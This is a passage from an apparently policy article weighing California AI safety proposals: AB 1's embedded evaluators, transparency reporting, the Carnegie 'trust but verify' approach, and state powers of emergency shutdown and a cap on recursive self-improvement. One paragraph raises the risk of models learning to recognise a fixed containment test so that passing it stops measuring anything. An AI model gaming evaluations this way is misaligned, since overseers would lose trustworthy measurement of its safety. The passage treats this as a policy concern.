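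The California bill would bring more companies under the law, as Washenko (2026) notes in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*. It counts a developer as large if it spends over $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. This would cover start-ups with billions in funding but few customers, which SB 53 largely misses. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *RTFB* that the threshold for a frontier model would also fall to 10^25 operations, the figure the EU uses. American and European lists of models would then be much easier to match.

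Embedded evaluators would see trade secrets and security weaknesses, and could leak them or take them to a rival employer. They might also grow too friendly with the people they work beside. Few people are qualified for the job, and the companies can pay them more than a state can. Johnson (2026) reports in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that lawmakers who want mandatory audits are still learning about the pitfalls. Having the state assign the evaluators removes one of these, since a developer couldn't pick the most lenient. But the evaluators would add little to California's register if they could report only whether a company had complied.

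Mowshowitz strongly supports AB 1, if legislators fix its technical problems, and expects it to pass in similar form. Bonta and some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind also support it. The bill was introduced only on 7 December, so its details may change considerably.

### Is it too early for stricter rules?

In his October report for AEI, Bailey calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. Keeping to that approach would cost companies the least, but the blanks in the table would remain unless legislators asked better questions.

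The Carnegie Endowment's "trust but verify" report takes a middle position. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe a dilemma in which acting too early may entrench ineffective policies, while waiting may leave society exposed to serious harm. The proposed answer is to let companies design their own safeguards and have government bodies check their claims. Done well, the checking would help with confidence and the strength of safeguards, but the state would have to pay for people able to do it. Cal OES has at least gained some expertise, as one of the report's writers now works there. (Another has joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.)

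California's November recommendations are much more prescriptive. Under them, the state would set baseline safety standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. It could also order an emergency shutdown and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. The testers would fill the same fields as AB 1's evaluators. The shutdown power and the cap might prevent a disaster, but they would add no information to a register.

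Bailey's objection is strong against fixed standards. If the state required a particular containment test and models learned to recognise it, companies could put their effort into passing a test that no longer measured anything. The objection is much weaker against a requirement to report near misses, because a badly chosen question wastes some time and the state can drop it the following year. California has also already seen what happens without the wider duty, so it would have some evidence to act on.

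None of these proposals would give officials the likelihood of the hospital scenario or the number of patients who would die in a week without records. Even if California passed all of them, it would still have to ask the hospitals and make its own estimate of the risk from models whose developers will never send it a report.
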